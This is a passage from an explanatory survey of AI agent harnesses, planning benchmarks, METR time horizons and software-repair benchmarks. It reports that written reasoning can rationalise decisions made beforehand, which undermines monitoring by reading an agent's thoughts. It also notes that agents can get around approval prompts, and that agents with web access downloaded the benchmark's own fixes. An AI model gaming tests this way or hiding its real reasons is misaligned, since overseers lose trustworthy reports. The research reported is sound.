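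The evidence about the examples is strong, but the evidence about the thoughts is weaker. Claude 3 Opus, which did best with the original prompt, lost almost half its successes when the thoughts had no relevant content. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus also played only 60 games per prompt, so gaps of about ten points could be due to chance.

Part of the collapse may have happened because the ReAct prompt describes the game almost entirely through examples, so a model asked to heat something may never have been shown the command for it. But missing commands can't explain the whole collapse. When the examples showed how to put away one object and the task was to put away two, GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9%, even though the prompt included every command it needed.

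This dependence on examples matters less for current agents, which usually get instructions and tool descriptions instead. For example, *Think or Remember* (2026) describes a released agent prompt with an instruction to write a thought before each action but no worked examples.

### The case for outside checkers

Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the three researchers behind that study, had already made a broader argument. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), he, Valmeekam and colleagues argued that language models can suggest plans but cannot reliably produce correct ones or check them. A model spends the same time on each token however hard the problem is, which they consider incompatible with principled reasoning.

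Their main evidence came from *PlanBench* (2022), a test built around puzzles such as Blocksworld. In Blocksworld, a hand rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. If C is on A and the goal is to have A on B, the plan must move C first. Across the test's domains, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal.

Scores fell to almost zero in Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same rules as Blocksworld but disguises the names of the actions and objects. The renaming does not affect a conventional planner. Kambhampati and colleagues took this as a sign that the models were retrieving familiar plans. In a graph-colouring test, GPT-4 did worse when asked to check its own work, because it rejected correct solutions it had already found.

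Kambhampati and colleagues propose a loop they call LLM-Modulo. The model suggests a plan, a separate program tests it and reports any errors, and the model tries again. The loop returns only plans that pass the test, so it may return none. With up to 15 rounds of feedback, the success rate rose to 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in Logistics, a puzzle about transporting packages. It reached only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld, where the model rarely suggested anything close to a solution.

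They also argue that enthusiasts for agents confuse acting with planning, since being able to call a tool does not mean that a series of calls will achieve anything. In ALFWorld the simulator acts as a checker, and mistakes there do little harm. A ReAct agent gets the same kind of feedback in any environment, but only after it has acted. Feedback at that point is good enough when a room booking is refused, but much less so when a payment has gone to the wrong account.

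### Planning scores after 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used reasoning model. Reasoning models are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, so they can use more tokens, and therefore more computation, on harder problems. This weakens the argument about time per token, which applies to a model that answers immediately.

Kambhampati's group tested o1-preview within a week of its release. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that the model solved 97.8% of 600 small Blocksworld problems, compared with 62.6% for the best earlier model. It solved 52.8% in Mystery Blocksworld, where no earlier model had reached 5%.

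o1-preview still solved only 23.6% of problems that needed at least 20 steps. When the goal was impossible, it identified this in 27% of cases and wrote a full but useless plan in 54%. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 small problems in about a quarter of a second each. o1-preview took 40 seconds per problem and cost $42 per hundred.

Later models closed most of the gap. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated 360 new problems in eight domains for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), which includes results for models from 2026. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and the conventional planners had 30 minutes per problem.

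| System | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than the winner of the latest international planning competition, and GPT-5 found a valid plan of 1,729 steps. Language models can therefore plan, at least in puzzles with complete information and fixed rules.

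Some researchers still attribute the progress to world knowledge. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) cites the lower scores on disguised problems as confirmation. That explanation fits DeepSeek-R1 much better than Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the names were made random, DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer problems and Gemini solved 6% fewer. Recognising domains from their structure alone may have helped Gemini, but it does not seem to explain much of its smaller drop. Gemini solved seven fewer problems in the four domains it often recognised, and also seven fewer in the four it never recognised.

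Conventional planners were still much better in some domains, such as Rovers, where the best of them solved 34 problems and Gemini solved 16. They also use a tiny fraction of the computing power and remain well ahead at finding the shortest plan.

Kambhampati's advice to check models' plans has held up better than his claim that models cannot plan. Even Gemini failed on almost a third of the problems, and Corrêa and colleagues used a separate program to decide which plans were valid. Without that program, a user would have to run a plan to find out whether it works. Many everyday tasks have no exact checker, because nobody has written down all of a company's scheduling rules or a customer's preferences.

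### Does the written reasoning drive the action?

ReAct's design assumes that a thought affects the action that follows. In an early example from ALFWorld, Yao and colleagues showed that a failing run succeeded after a person deleted one false sentence from a thought and added hints to another. Kambhampati's group is more sceptical. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) argues that there is little evidence for calling such text "thinking" and that doing so creates false confidence.

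Some decisions seem to be made before the model writes out its reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether two small reasoning models would call a tool. They trained a simple classifier on the models' activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. Given one case that would end in a tool call and one that would not, the classifier ranked the first higher more than 90% of the time, before the model had written any reasoning.

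The researchers then altered the activations to push the model towards or away from a tool call. The strongest setting reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and test, and the written reasoning often justified the new choice. When asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, a model normally explained that it couldn't. With its activations altered, it wrote reasoning that led to setting the volume to 100.

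Whether to call a tool is often obvious from the request and the list of tools, so an early decision is not very surprising. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested a decision that the model has to work out. An agent had to archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. Occasional messages reported that a file's lock had changed without giving its new state, so the agent had to reconstruct it from the history. Without written reasoning, the model Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file. With reasoning at each step, it broke the rule in about 2% of them.

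The content of the reasoning mattered. Replacing it with the same number of dots did not give the same benefit, and neither did an accurate table of the locks. When the researchers inserted reasoning written for a history with one different lock, the model acted on it even though it contradicted the model's own history. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found, in simple grid worlds, that actions followed reasoning transplanted from other decisions.

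These findings are compatible. A model may need no written reasoning for a choice that its input already settles, but it can depend heavily on that reasoning when it has to combine several facts. Transplant experiments show that the text can control an action, but not that it always does or that it gives the real reason. Someone who checks on an agent by reading its thoughts will therefore learn something, but may miss a decision the model made before writing them.

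Training can also change how closely an agent's actions follow the text before them. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) describes a test with 400 pairs of possible actions from ALFWorld, in which researchers inserted a plausible but wrong argument for the worse action. The original model followed the argument 81.75% of the time, compared with 28.25% after it was trained to judge which of two actions was better. This makes the agent harder to mislead, but it also makes the text before an action a less reliable guide to what the agent will do.

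Current reasoning models often have two kinds of thought. *Think or Remember* distinguishes the visible thoughts a model writes in response to a ReAct-style prompt from its native reasoning, which has its own format and its own rules about what stays in the context. A harness can keep one kind and drop the other. For example, Qwen3's standard settings remove native reasoning from earlier turns.

In Mouseli and Moayedi's experiment, removing the model's earlier reasoning made little difference over eight turns as long as the model reasoned again on each turn. Over sixteen turns, keeping the earlier reasoning cut rule-breaking from 4.6% to 1.7%. But old notes did not reliably replace new reasoning. When a note correctly described a file as unlocked and a later message reported that it had been locked, Qwen3-8B without new reasoning still moved the file in 31 of 75 cases.

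## Auto-GPT and OpenClaw: open-ended agents in 2023 and 2026

ReAct had at most seven turns to answer a question with a known answer. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, programmers were running similar loops with no fixed limit on turns and any goal a user typed. *Hype grows over "autonomous" AI agents that loop GPT-4 outputs* (Creative Collaboration, April 2023) describes homemade scripts that could repeat steps and start new instances of the model as needed. The most popular was Auto-GPT, which the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published under the name Significant Gravitas. *Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023) reports that it gained 44,000 stars, a kind of bookmark on the code-sharing site GitHub, in seven days.

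The programmer Peter Steinberger began OpenClaw in late 2025, and in early 2026 it became popular about as quickly as Auto-GPT had. Like Auto-GPT, it is a free program that works towards whatever goal its user sets. Auto-GPT became known for getting stuck, while many people use OpenClaw as a personal assistant. Both the models and the harnesses improved in those three years, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the difference.

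### Auto-GPT's prompt, plan, memory and commands

Auto-GPT asked the user to give the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. In April 2023 the programmer Dan Corin set up an agent called "Finance-GPT" to help allocate money. Thought Eddies' *Auto-GPT* lists the agent's goals: to identify stocks and funds to buy, draw up a list of trades, and "continuously evaluate portfolio performance" and make adjustments.

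At every turn the harness placed these goals at the top of the model's input. Below them came standing instructions, such as to decide without the user's help and to save important information to files because short-term memory was limited. Then came a list of about twenty commands and the required format for the reply. Here is an invented reply in that format:

```json
{"thoughts": {
   "text": "I should check the state of the market first.",
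   "reasoning": "Recent prices will help me choose what to buy.",
   "plan": "- search for market news\n- compare funds\n- list trades",
   "criticism": "I should not rely on a single source.",
   "speak": "I will look up the market."},
 "command": {"name": "google", "args": {"input": "stock market today"}}}
```

Finance-GPT's actual first step was similar. According to Corin's *Auto-GPT* (2023), the model reasoned that it needed current market information and decided to start with a Google search.

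The "plan" field was the agent's task list. The model wrote a new one each turn, and the harness never checked whether the agent had carried out or dropped an item. BabyAGI, a rival project by the investor Yohei Nakajima, kept its list in code. One model call did the first task, another proposed new tasks and a third put them in order.

The commands let the model search the web, read web pages, write files, run Python programs and end the run. Another started a second model instance for a subtask. New Atlas' *The insane promise* compares the main model to a project manager who breaks a job into steps and delegates them.

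GPT-4's context window held about 8,000 tokens, so a few web pages could fill it. The harness included as many recent messages as would fit and saved each reply and its result in a memory store. It searched the store using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that similar texts get similar lists. At each turn, the harness computed an embedding of the latest messages and added the ten closest entries to the input. This method finds text on the same subject, but the closest entries may leave out a fact the agent needs, and the method does not sort them by time. Later in 2023, the developers dropped support for the specialised databases that had held these entries.

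By default, Auto-GPT users had to approve each command. A "continuous mode" removed that step, and TechTarget warns that it could run up large bills. At OpenAI's 2023 prices, a turn with 7,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens cost about 24 cents, so a hundred turns cost about $24, whether or not they achieved anything.

### How the runs failed

Most of the evidence about Auto-GPT's failures comes from users' reports, which show what went wrong but not how often. The developers themselves made modest claims. Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT* calls the program an experiment, and the limitations listed in its documentation include that it may not perform well on complex business tasks, adding, "if it actually does, please share your results!"

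The most common complaint about Auto-GPT was that it repeated itself. Chatterjee, in *You Shouldn’t Get on the AutoGPT Hype Train Yet. Here's Why*, reports that the program often got stuck in loops and ran for long periods without a result. ReAct had the same problem on a smaller scale. After a model has made three similar searches, its most likely next step is often a fourth. The problem was worse in Auto-GPT because a failed attempt could drop out of the context window, leaving the model with no record of it.

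Runs also drifted from their goals. In TechTarget's example, a user asks for research on waterproof shoes and the agent researches only shoelaces. The goal was at the top of the prompt at every turn, but the recent messages, all about laces, probably had more influence on the next step. TechTarget instead attributes the error to a misunderstanding of the task's scope.

Finally, the runs had no reliable end. The program stopped when the model chose the command for finishing, and no test checked whether it had reached the goals. A run could therefore stop too early or continue long after the useful work was done. Finance-GPT's third goal, to "continuously" evaluate a portfolio, could never be completed.

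### The arithmetic of long tasks

Even a good agent has trouble with long tasks if one mistake can ruin them. Suppose each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the task needs all $n$ steps. Then

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n .$$

With $p = 0.99$ and $n = 100$, this is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
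| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 693 |

The last column is approximately $0.69/(1-p)$, so dividing the error rate by ten makes the manageable task about ten times longer. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks tiny on a test of single steps, but it can determine whether an agent is useful.

The obvious objection is that agents notice mistakes and repair them. When the booking system refuses Room 5, the agent tries Room 7. If an agent makes an error with probability $e$ at each step and repairs a fraction $r$ of its errors before they do harm, then

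$$P(\text{success}) = \big(1 - e(1-r)\big)^n .$$

With $e = 0.01$ and $r = 0.9$, the success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%, although the agent makes as many errors as before.

The value of $r$ depends on the environment as well as the agent. A failed test or a refused booking is easy to notice, but a wrong figure in a spreadsheet may look like a correct one. Some errors can't be undone. Steps also aren't independent. In Auto-GPT's loops, one bad step made the next more likely to be bad, so a long run could do worse than $p^n$ suggests.

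### METR's measurements

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has measured how success changes with the length of a task. Kwa, Bloom and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks and then ran AI agents on the same set. Their measure, the 50% time horizon, is the human working time of tasks that an agent completes half the time. To find it, METR fits a curve that can be written as

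$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}},$$

where $t$ is the time a human expert takes, $h$ is the horizon and $b$ sets how steeply success falls.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Stringing short tasks together doesn't produce a long horizon, because METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. An agent with no ability to correct its mistakes could hardly finish such a task.

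| Model | Year | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a work week |

The figures for the two Claude models come from Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of that year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from a report by The Information, cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which also cites a doubling time of 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon grew 480-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, or almost nine doublings in about three and a half years.

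The individual figures are much less certain than the trend. Claude Opus 4.6's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January 2026 METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, according to its announcement (METR, 2026). But in a March analysis of the method, METR (2026) noted that no task took more than 30 hours, and by May it was calling measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

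The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons under several assumptions about those times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every recalculation.

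The results may not apply outside METR's tasks, most of which involve software and have clear instructions and an automatic check. Models did worse on the new tasks that need judgement. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations in the November update useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

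*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a far larger gap. Naam estimates from other benchmark scores that the best models of September 2026 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam also derives horizons of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data on its internal work and about 9 minutes from Google's. The benchmark estimate is 133 times the OpenAI figure and 177 times the Google figure. When Naam compares the same models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

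These ratios probably exaggerate the difference in ability. Naam acknowledges the objection that some internal tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth of a company's requests were impossible or too vague to complete, no agent could reach 80% success, and an agent's 80% horizon would depend mainly on how those requests were spread across task lengths. But people give their assistants vague requests, so the lower figures may better predict what an OpenClaw user will experience.

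### Does an agent fail at a constant rate?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a simpler formula fitted METR's early data well. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. If $T$ is the 50% horizon, then

$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/T} .$$

This is the formula for radioactive decay, and $T$ is the agent's half-life. It is also $p^n$ with minutes in place of steps. An agent with a five-minute half-life has a 13% chance of failing each minute, and one with a 40-hour half-life has about a 0.03% chance. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* gives one possible reason, which is that a task may consist of a series of steps and failing any one of them can end the attempt.

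Hamilton (2026) reanalysed the data with a formula that has one more parameter:

$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-(t/T)^{\kappa}} .$$

With $\kappa = 1$, this is Ord's model. When $\kappa$ is below 1, the failure rate falls as tasks get longer. mstak999's *The Half-Life Tax* gives Hamilton's estimates of $\kappa$ as roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and 0.37 for people. Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The table shows how much $\kappa$ matters for an agent with a 40-hour horizon.

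| Human working time | Constant rate ($\kappa = 1$) | Falling rate ($\kappa = 0.7$) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 98% | 95% |
| 10 hours | 84% | 77% |
| 40 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 80 hours | 25% | 32% |
| 160 hours | 6% | 16% |

Under the revised model, the agent does better on very long tasks and worse on short ones. It fails 5% of one-hour tasks instead of 2%. The worse performance on short tasks is bad for users, because most of what people ask an assistant to do is short. Hamilton also criticises METR's curve for predicting almost no errors on easy tasks, when even the best systems sometimes fail at random. Hamilton's formula has the same defect in principle, because its predicted success rate also approaches 100% as tasks become very short.

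The falling rate could arise without any repair, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. In METR's example, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third. METR runs each task six times. If the runs were independent and each task had the chance of success that Ord's model predicts for its length, only 3–7% of these tasks would have the same result all six times. So the outcome depends a great deal on which task the agent gets. Even if the rate within each task is constant, the overall rate can fall because the longest tasks an agent completes tend to be the kinds it finds easy.

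Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another departure from Ord's model. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty hardly increased between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, and rose more steadily elsewhere. Improving from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Ord's formula is still useful for a rough estimate, but it shouldn't be taken as a description of what happens inside a run.

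### One turn in a 2026 harness

Several other agents are closely related to OpenClaw. Pi, from the company Earendil, is a small coding agent, OpenCode is another coding agent, and Hermes, from Nous Research, is a personal assistant like OpenClaw. Earendil's *What is a Harness?* (2026) gives an example that applies to all of them, in which a parent asks for a comparison of the local primary schools, with test scores and a recommendation.

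The harness first assembles the system prompt, the standing instructions that go to the model with every request. Earendil compares it to what a new employee hears on the first day. Pi keeps this text short, while OpenClaw adds the contents of several files about the assistant's character, its user and its duties. The harness also adds tool descriptions. A translation layer then converts everything into the format used by the chosen model's provider, so the parent could send the same request to three models and compare the answers.

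The model searches for the scores, and searches again if one school's are missing. It then writes code to make a spreadsheet, checks the spreadsheet against the request and emails it. The basic loop is the same as ReAct's, and Auto-GPT could have attempted all of this. The main changes are in what surrounds the loop.

Handling old context is one example. Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens, instructions and tools take up 20,000, and each school's web pages add 9,000. The window would be full after 20 schools. Before that happens, the harness uses a model to summarise the older part of the conversation and replaces that part with the summary, which developers call compaction. The recent messages usually stay word for word. If a 4,000-token summary replaces the pages for the first twelve schools, it frees 104,000 tokens. The summary gives the agent a record of what it has done, in order,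 which Auto-GPT's ten closest memories could not guarantee, but it can leave out a detail that the agent needs later.

Information that must outlast the conversation goes into files. In early 2026 OpenClaw used plain text files, with a dated one for each day's notes and another for lasting facts and preferences. It also gave the model a turn to save anything important before compaction. A month later, the model can read in these files that the parent has no car. Users can also open and correct the files, which was much harder with Auto-GPT's embeddings. But a false note does more lasting damage than a false sentence in a conversation, because the harness will keep supplying it to the model.

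The agent can also delegate. OpenClaw's main model might start a second instance to read one school's 80-page inspection report. The second instance works in its own context window and sends back half a page. Auto-GPT also had a command for this, but it usually delegated to a weaker model, GPT-3.5. Delegation keeps the main context short, but the main model has to rely on half a page that it hasn't checked. Guo and colleagues describe a further step, in which the harness sends planning, coding and checking to different models according to their strengths.

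OpenCode's permission checks let users decide which kinds of action run freely, which need approval and which are forbidden. This is more practical than Auto-GPT's choice between requiring approval for every action and requiring it for none, since people who have to approve fifty harmless searches may stop reading the requests. The programmer Mario Zechner introduced Pi in late 2025 without approval prompts, arguing that an agent that can write and run code can get around them. He recommended running Pi in an isolated container if safety was a concern. Isolation limits the damage better than an approval prompt, but it can't protect a parent whose assistant has legitimate access to the family's email and sends the wrong message.

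Personal assistants also run on a schedule, which solves the problem with Finance-GPT's third goal, to "continuously evaluate" a portfolio. OpenClaw can run once every morning, read its notes, check the prices and stop, so each run ends even though the task is ongoing.

### The same model in four harnesses

For *A Visual Guide to Agent Harnesses* (2026), Maarten Grootendorst read the source code of these four programs, using fixed versions because they change so fast. Grootendorst concludes that the same model becomes a completely different agent in each.

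| | Pi | OpenCode | Hermes | OpenClaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads, edits and runs code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Personal-assistant layer | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Distinctive feature | Minimal design | One server for several kinds of client | Feeds learned skills back into memory | More than 30 chat channels |

The personal-assistant layer includes connections to chat services, memory about the user and scheduled wake-ups. With the same model, Pi and OpenClaw may fix a bug in much the same way, but only OpenClaw comes with the parts needed to send a reminder on Friday. Early versions of OpenClaw used Pi's code for the agent loop, so the large difference between the two agents was almost entirely outside the loop.

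The loop takes little code. Grootendorst's teaching example, TinyAgent, has about 600 lines and turns Google's Gemma 4 model into an agent with memory, tools, planning and sub-agents. The production harnesses are far larger because they also handle long sessions, guardrails and connections to other services.

Grootendorst adds that the harness arguably influences the output as much as the model does, or more. The source code can't settle this, because it only shows what each agent can do. Comparing how well they do it requires running them on the same tasks.

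### What changed in the model and what changed in the harness

Some differences between Auto-GPT and OpenClaw clearly come from the harness. OpenClaw has a chat channel, a schedule, readable memory files and separate permissions for different actions, and a better model would not have given Auto-GPT any of these. The larger context window comes from the model, as does most of the agent's ability to write a valid tool call, try a different query after one fails and recognise when the work is complete.

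METR's series is the best evidence of how much of the improvement came from the model. Its tasks don't require chat channels or memory from a month earlier, yet the time horizon still grew from minutes to days. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since METR chooses a suitable harness for each model, sometimes ReAct and sometimes a product such as Claude Code or Codex. According to a comment on the forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, METR tested Claude Code and Codex against its own harnesses and found no significant difference. If that is right, the harness explains little of the growth on those tasks. It may explain much more in work that lasts for weeks, which METR's tasks don't cover.

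Training also moves abilities from the harness into the model. Auto-GPT had to prompt its model for a plan, self-criticism and valid JSON at every turn. Developers now train models to plan, call tools and recover from errors, which Guo and colleagues call internalisation. This training is probably one reason Pi works with such a short prompt.

Fully separating the effect of the model from that of the harness would require running both models in both harnesses. GPT-4 might not run in OpenClaw, because the instructions and tool descriptions could fill most of GPT-4's 8,000-token window. A 2026 model would run in Auto-GPT's original code and would probably repeat itself much less. But the code would still cut the history to fit GPT-4's window, and Finance-GPT would still have no way to pause overnight and resume in the morning.

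## Repairing software: one model in different harnesses

Software repair is well suited to separating the model's effect from the harness's, because tests can check the result automatically and many teams have run the same models in their own harnesses. In 2024, a better harness could raise a model's score a lot. In the most careful recent experiments, switching between well-built harnesses usually changes the score about as much as rerunning the same agent. Larger gaps remain for some models and for more open-ended work, and they are common on leaderboards for command-line tasks.

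### Two benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each is a real GitHub issue, typically a bug report. The agent receives the issue and the project's code, and must change the code so that it passes tests the agent cannot see. According to the *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard page, software engineers checked every task.

In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) found flawed tasks in SWE-bench Lite, an earlier version of the benchmark with 300 bug fixes. The issue contained the exact fix in 4.3% of the tasks, lacked critical information in 10%, and suggested a misleading solution in 5%.

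Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, such as compiling a program, training a model or configuring a system, which an agent carries out by typing commands. Each task consists of an instruction, an isolated computer environment, a set of tests and a reference solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). The tests check the state of the environment after the agent finishes. The benchmark comes with a simple harness called Terminus 2, which works with any model.

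### SWE-agent: better commands for the same model

Programmers usually fix bugs in editors that show line numbers, search a whole project and underline mistakes, rather than with bare system commands. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) gave a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, comparable help. They redesigned the commands it could use and the text those commands returned, but left the model itself unchanged.

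In one SWE-agent example, the model had to add a check to a file of 3,093 lines. The file viewer showed at most 100 lines at a time, with line numbers and a count of the lines above and below. The model wrote `edit 404:407` followed by the new code, and the harness replaced those four lines and displayed the result. The harness ran a linter, a program that looks for errors in code, before accepting each edit. If the edit introduced an error such as broken syntax, the harness discarded the edit and showed the model the error. Search commands listed up to 50 matches; if there were more, they returned a request for a narrower query. To save space, the harness reduced all but the last five observations to a single line each.

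GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% of SWE-bench Lite with these commands and 11.0% with only the Linux command line. Yang and colleagues then changed one part of the design at a time.

| Version of SWE-agent | Solved |
| --- | --- |
| Full design | 18.0% |
| No worked example in the prompt | 16.3% |
| No special search commands | 15.7% |
| All earlier observations kept in full | 15.0% |
| Whole file shown instead of 100 lines | 12.7% |
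| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |

The model did worse with search results shown one at a time than with no search commands. People often search this way and stop when they find what they need, but the model tended to look at every match, which could use up its budget or its context window. Showing the model more text in the file viewer or the history also lowered its score. With 300 tasks, each score has a standard error of about two points, so the smallest differences may be due to chance, but the loss from removing the edit command is much less likely to be.

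### Agentless and mini-SWE-agent

Xia and colleagues questioned whether software repair needed an agent loop. An agent might take 30 or 40 turns on one bug, and a wrong step early on could mislead it for the rest of the run. Their system, Agentless, follows a fixed sequence, which makes it a workflow in Anthropic's terms:

1. *Locating.* The model reads the issue and a list of the project's files, and picks the suspicious ones. An embedding search adds files whose code resembles the issue. The model then sees an outline of these files, chooses classes and functions from it, and finally reads their code to decide where to edit.
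2. *Repairing.* The model writes several possible patches for those places.
3. *Checking.* The model writes tests that should reproduce the bug. A program runs them, together with the project's existing tests, and uses the results to rank the patches. It submits the best one.

Agentless solved 32.0% of SWE-bench Lite at an average cost of $0.70, the best result of any open-source system at the time. In comparisons that Guo and colleagues collected, GPT-4o solved 23.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified when run in SWE-agent and 38.8% when run in Agentless, a difference of 78 tasks.

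This does not show that the loop was the problem. Agentless generates several patches and uses tests to choose among them, so part of its advantage may come from having more attempts. AutoCodeRover, in which the model searches the code step by step, solved 38.4% with GPT-4o, almost the same as Agentless. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, the agent OpenHands solved 53.0% and Agentless solved 50.8%.

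The SWE-agent team later built a simpler harness, mini-SWE-agent, which has about 100 lines of code and gives the model one tool, the command line. It never shortens the history, so a run ends if the context window fills up. GPT-4 Turbo did badly in a similar setup in 2024, but Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.8% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with mini-SWE-agent. It solved 77.6%, or four more tasks, in OpenHands, which adds file editing, web browsing and an interactive Python environment.

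### Newer models against better harnesses

Guo and colleagues' figures allow comparisons between different harnesses running the same model, and between different models in the same harness.

| Benchmark | Kept the same | Changed | Scores | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-4o | SWE-agent to Agentless | 23.2% to 38.8% | 15.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 4.5 | mini-SWE-agent to OpenHands | 76.8% to 77.6% | 0.8 |
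| SWE-bench Verified | mini-SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 | 52.8% to 76.8% | 24.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Terminus 2 to SageAgent | 64.7% to 78.4% | 13.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI to TongAgents | 59.4% to 80.2% | 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Terminus 2 | GPT-5 to GPT-5.3-Codex | 35.2% to 64.7% | 29.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Codex CLI | GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | 49.6% to 82.2% | 32.6 |

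On Terminal-Bench, 20 models had results in at least three harnesses. The median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 13.6 points, and for 14 of the models it was at least 10 points.

The median gap is well above what chance alone would produce. Each entry covers 445 attempts, five per task, so rerunning an agent that passes 70% of them would typically change its score by about two points. If the harnesses were identical, the best and worst of three would still differ by about four points, and the best and worst of nine by about six.

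The model changes produced the largest gains in the table, but they span several releases. Comparing GPT-5.3-Codex with its immediate predecessor, or comparing two similar harnesses, would give a smaller difference. The table therefore cannot show whether the model or the harness matters more in general. Because SWE-bench's fixes are public, some may also be in the newer models' training data.

### Why leaderboards mislead

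Guo and colleagues warn that their comparisons are observational. Teams submit results with different prompts, budgets and model versions, and the reasoning setting alone can affect the score more than the harness does. In mini-SWE-agent, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with extended thinking and 74.4% with medium reasoning, a difference three times as large as the one from switching to OpenHands.

A difference between model versions can be mistaken for a difference between harnesses, as the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet show. They range from 33.6% in SWE-agent to 53.6% in a harness called PatchPilot, but the SWE-agent result dates from June 2024, four months before the release of the version that Guo and colleagues name for other entries. The scores in the other five harnesses are within 4.6 points of each other.

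Agents with internet access can also look up the answer. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found that in early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the project's own fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. The researchers discarded those runs and cut off network access. Otherwise, a harness with a good web tool could score higher without making its model better at repairing code.

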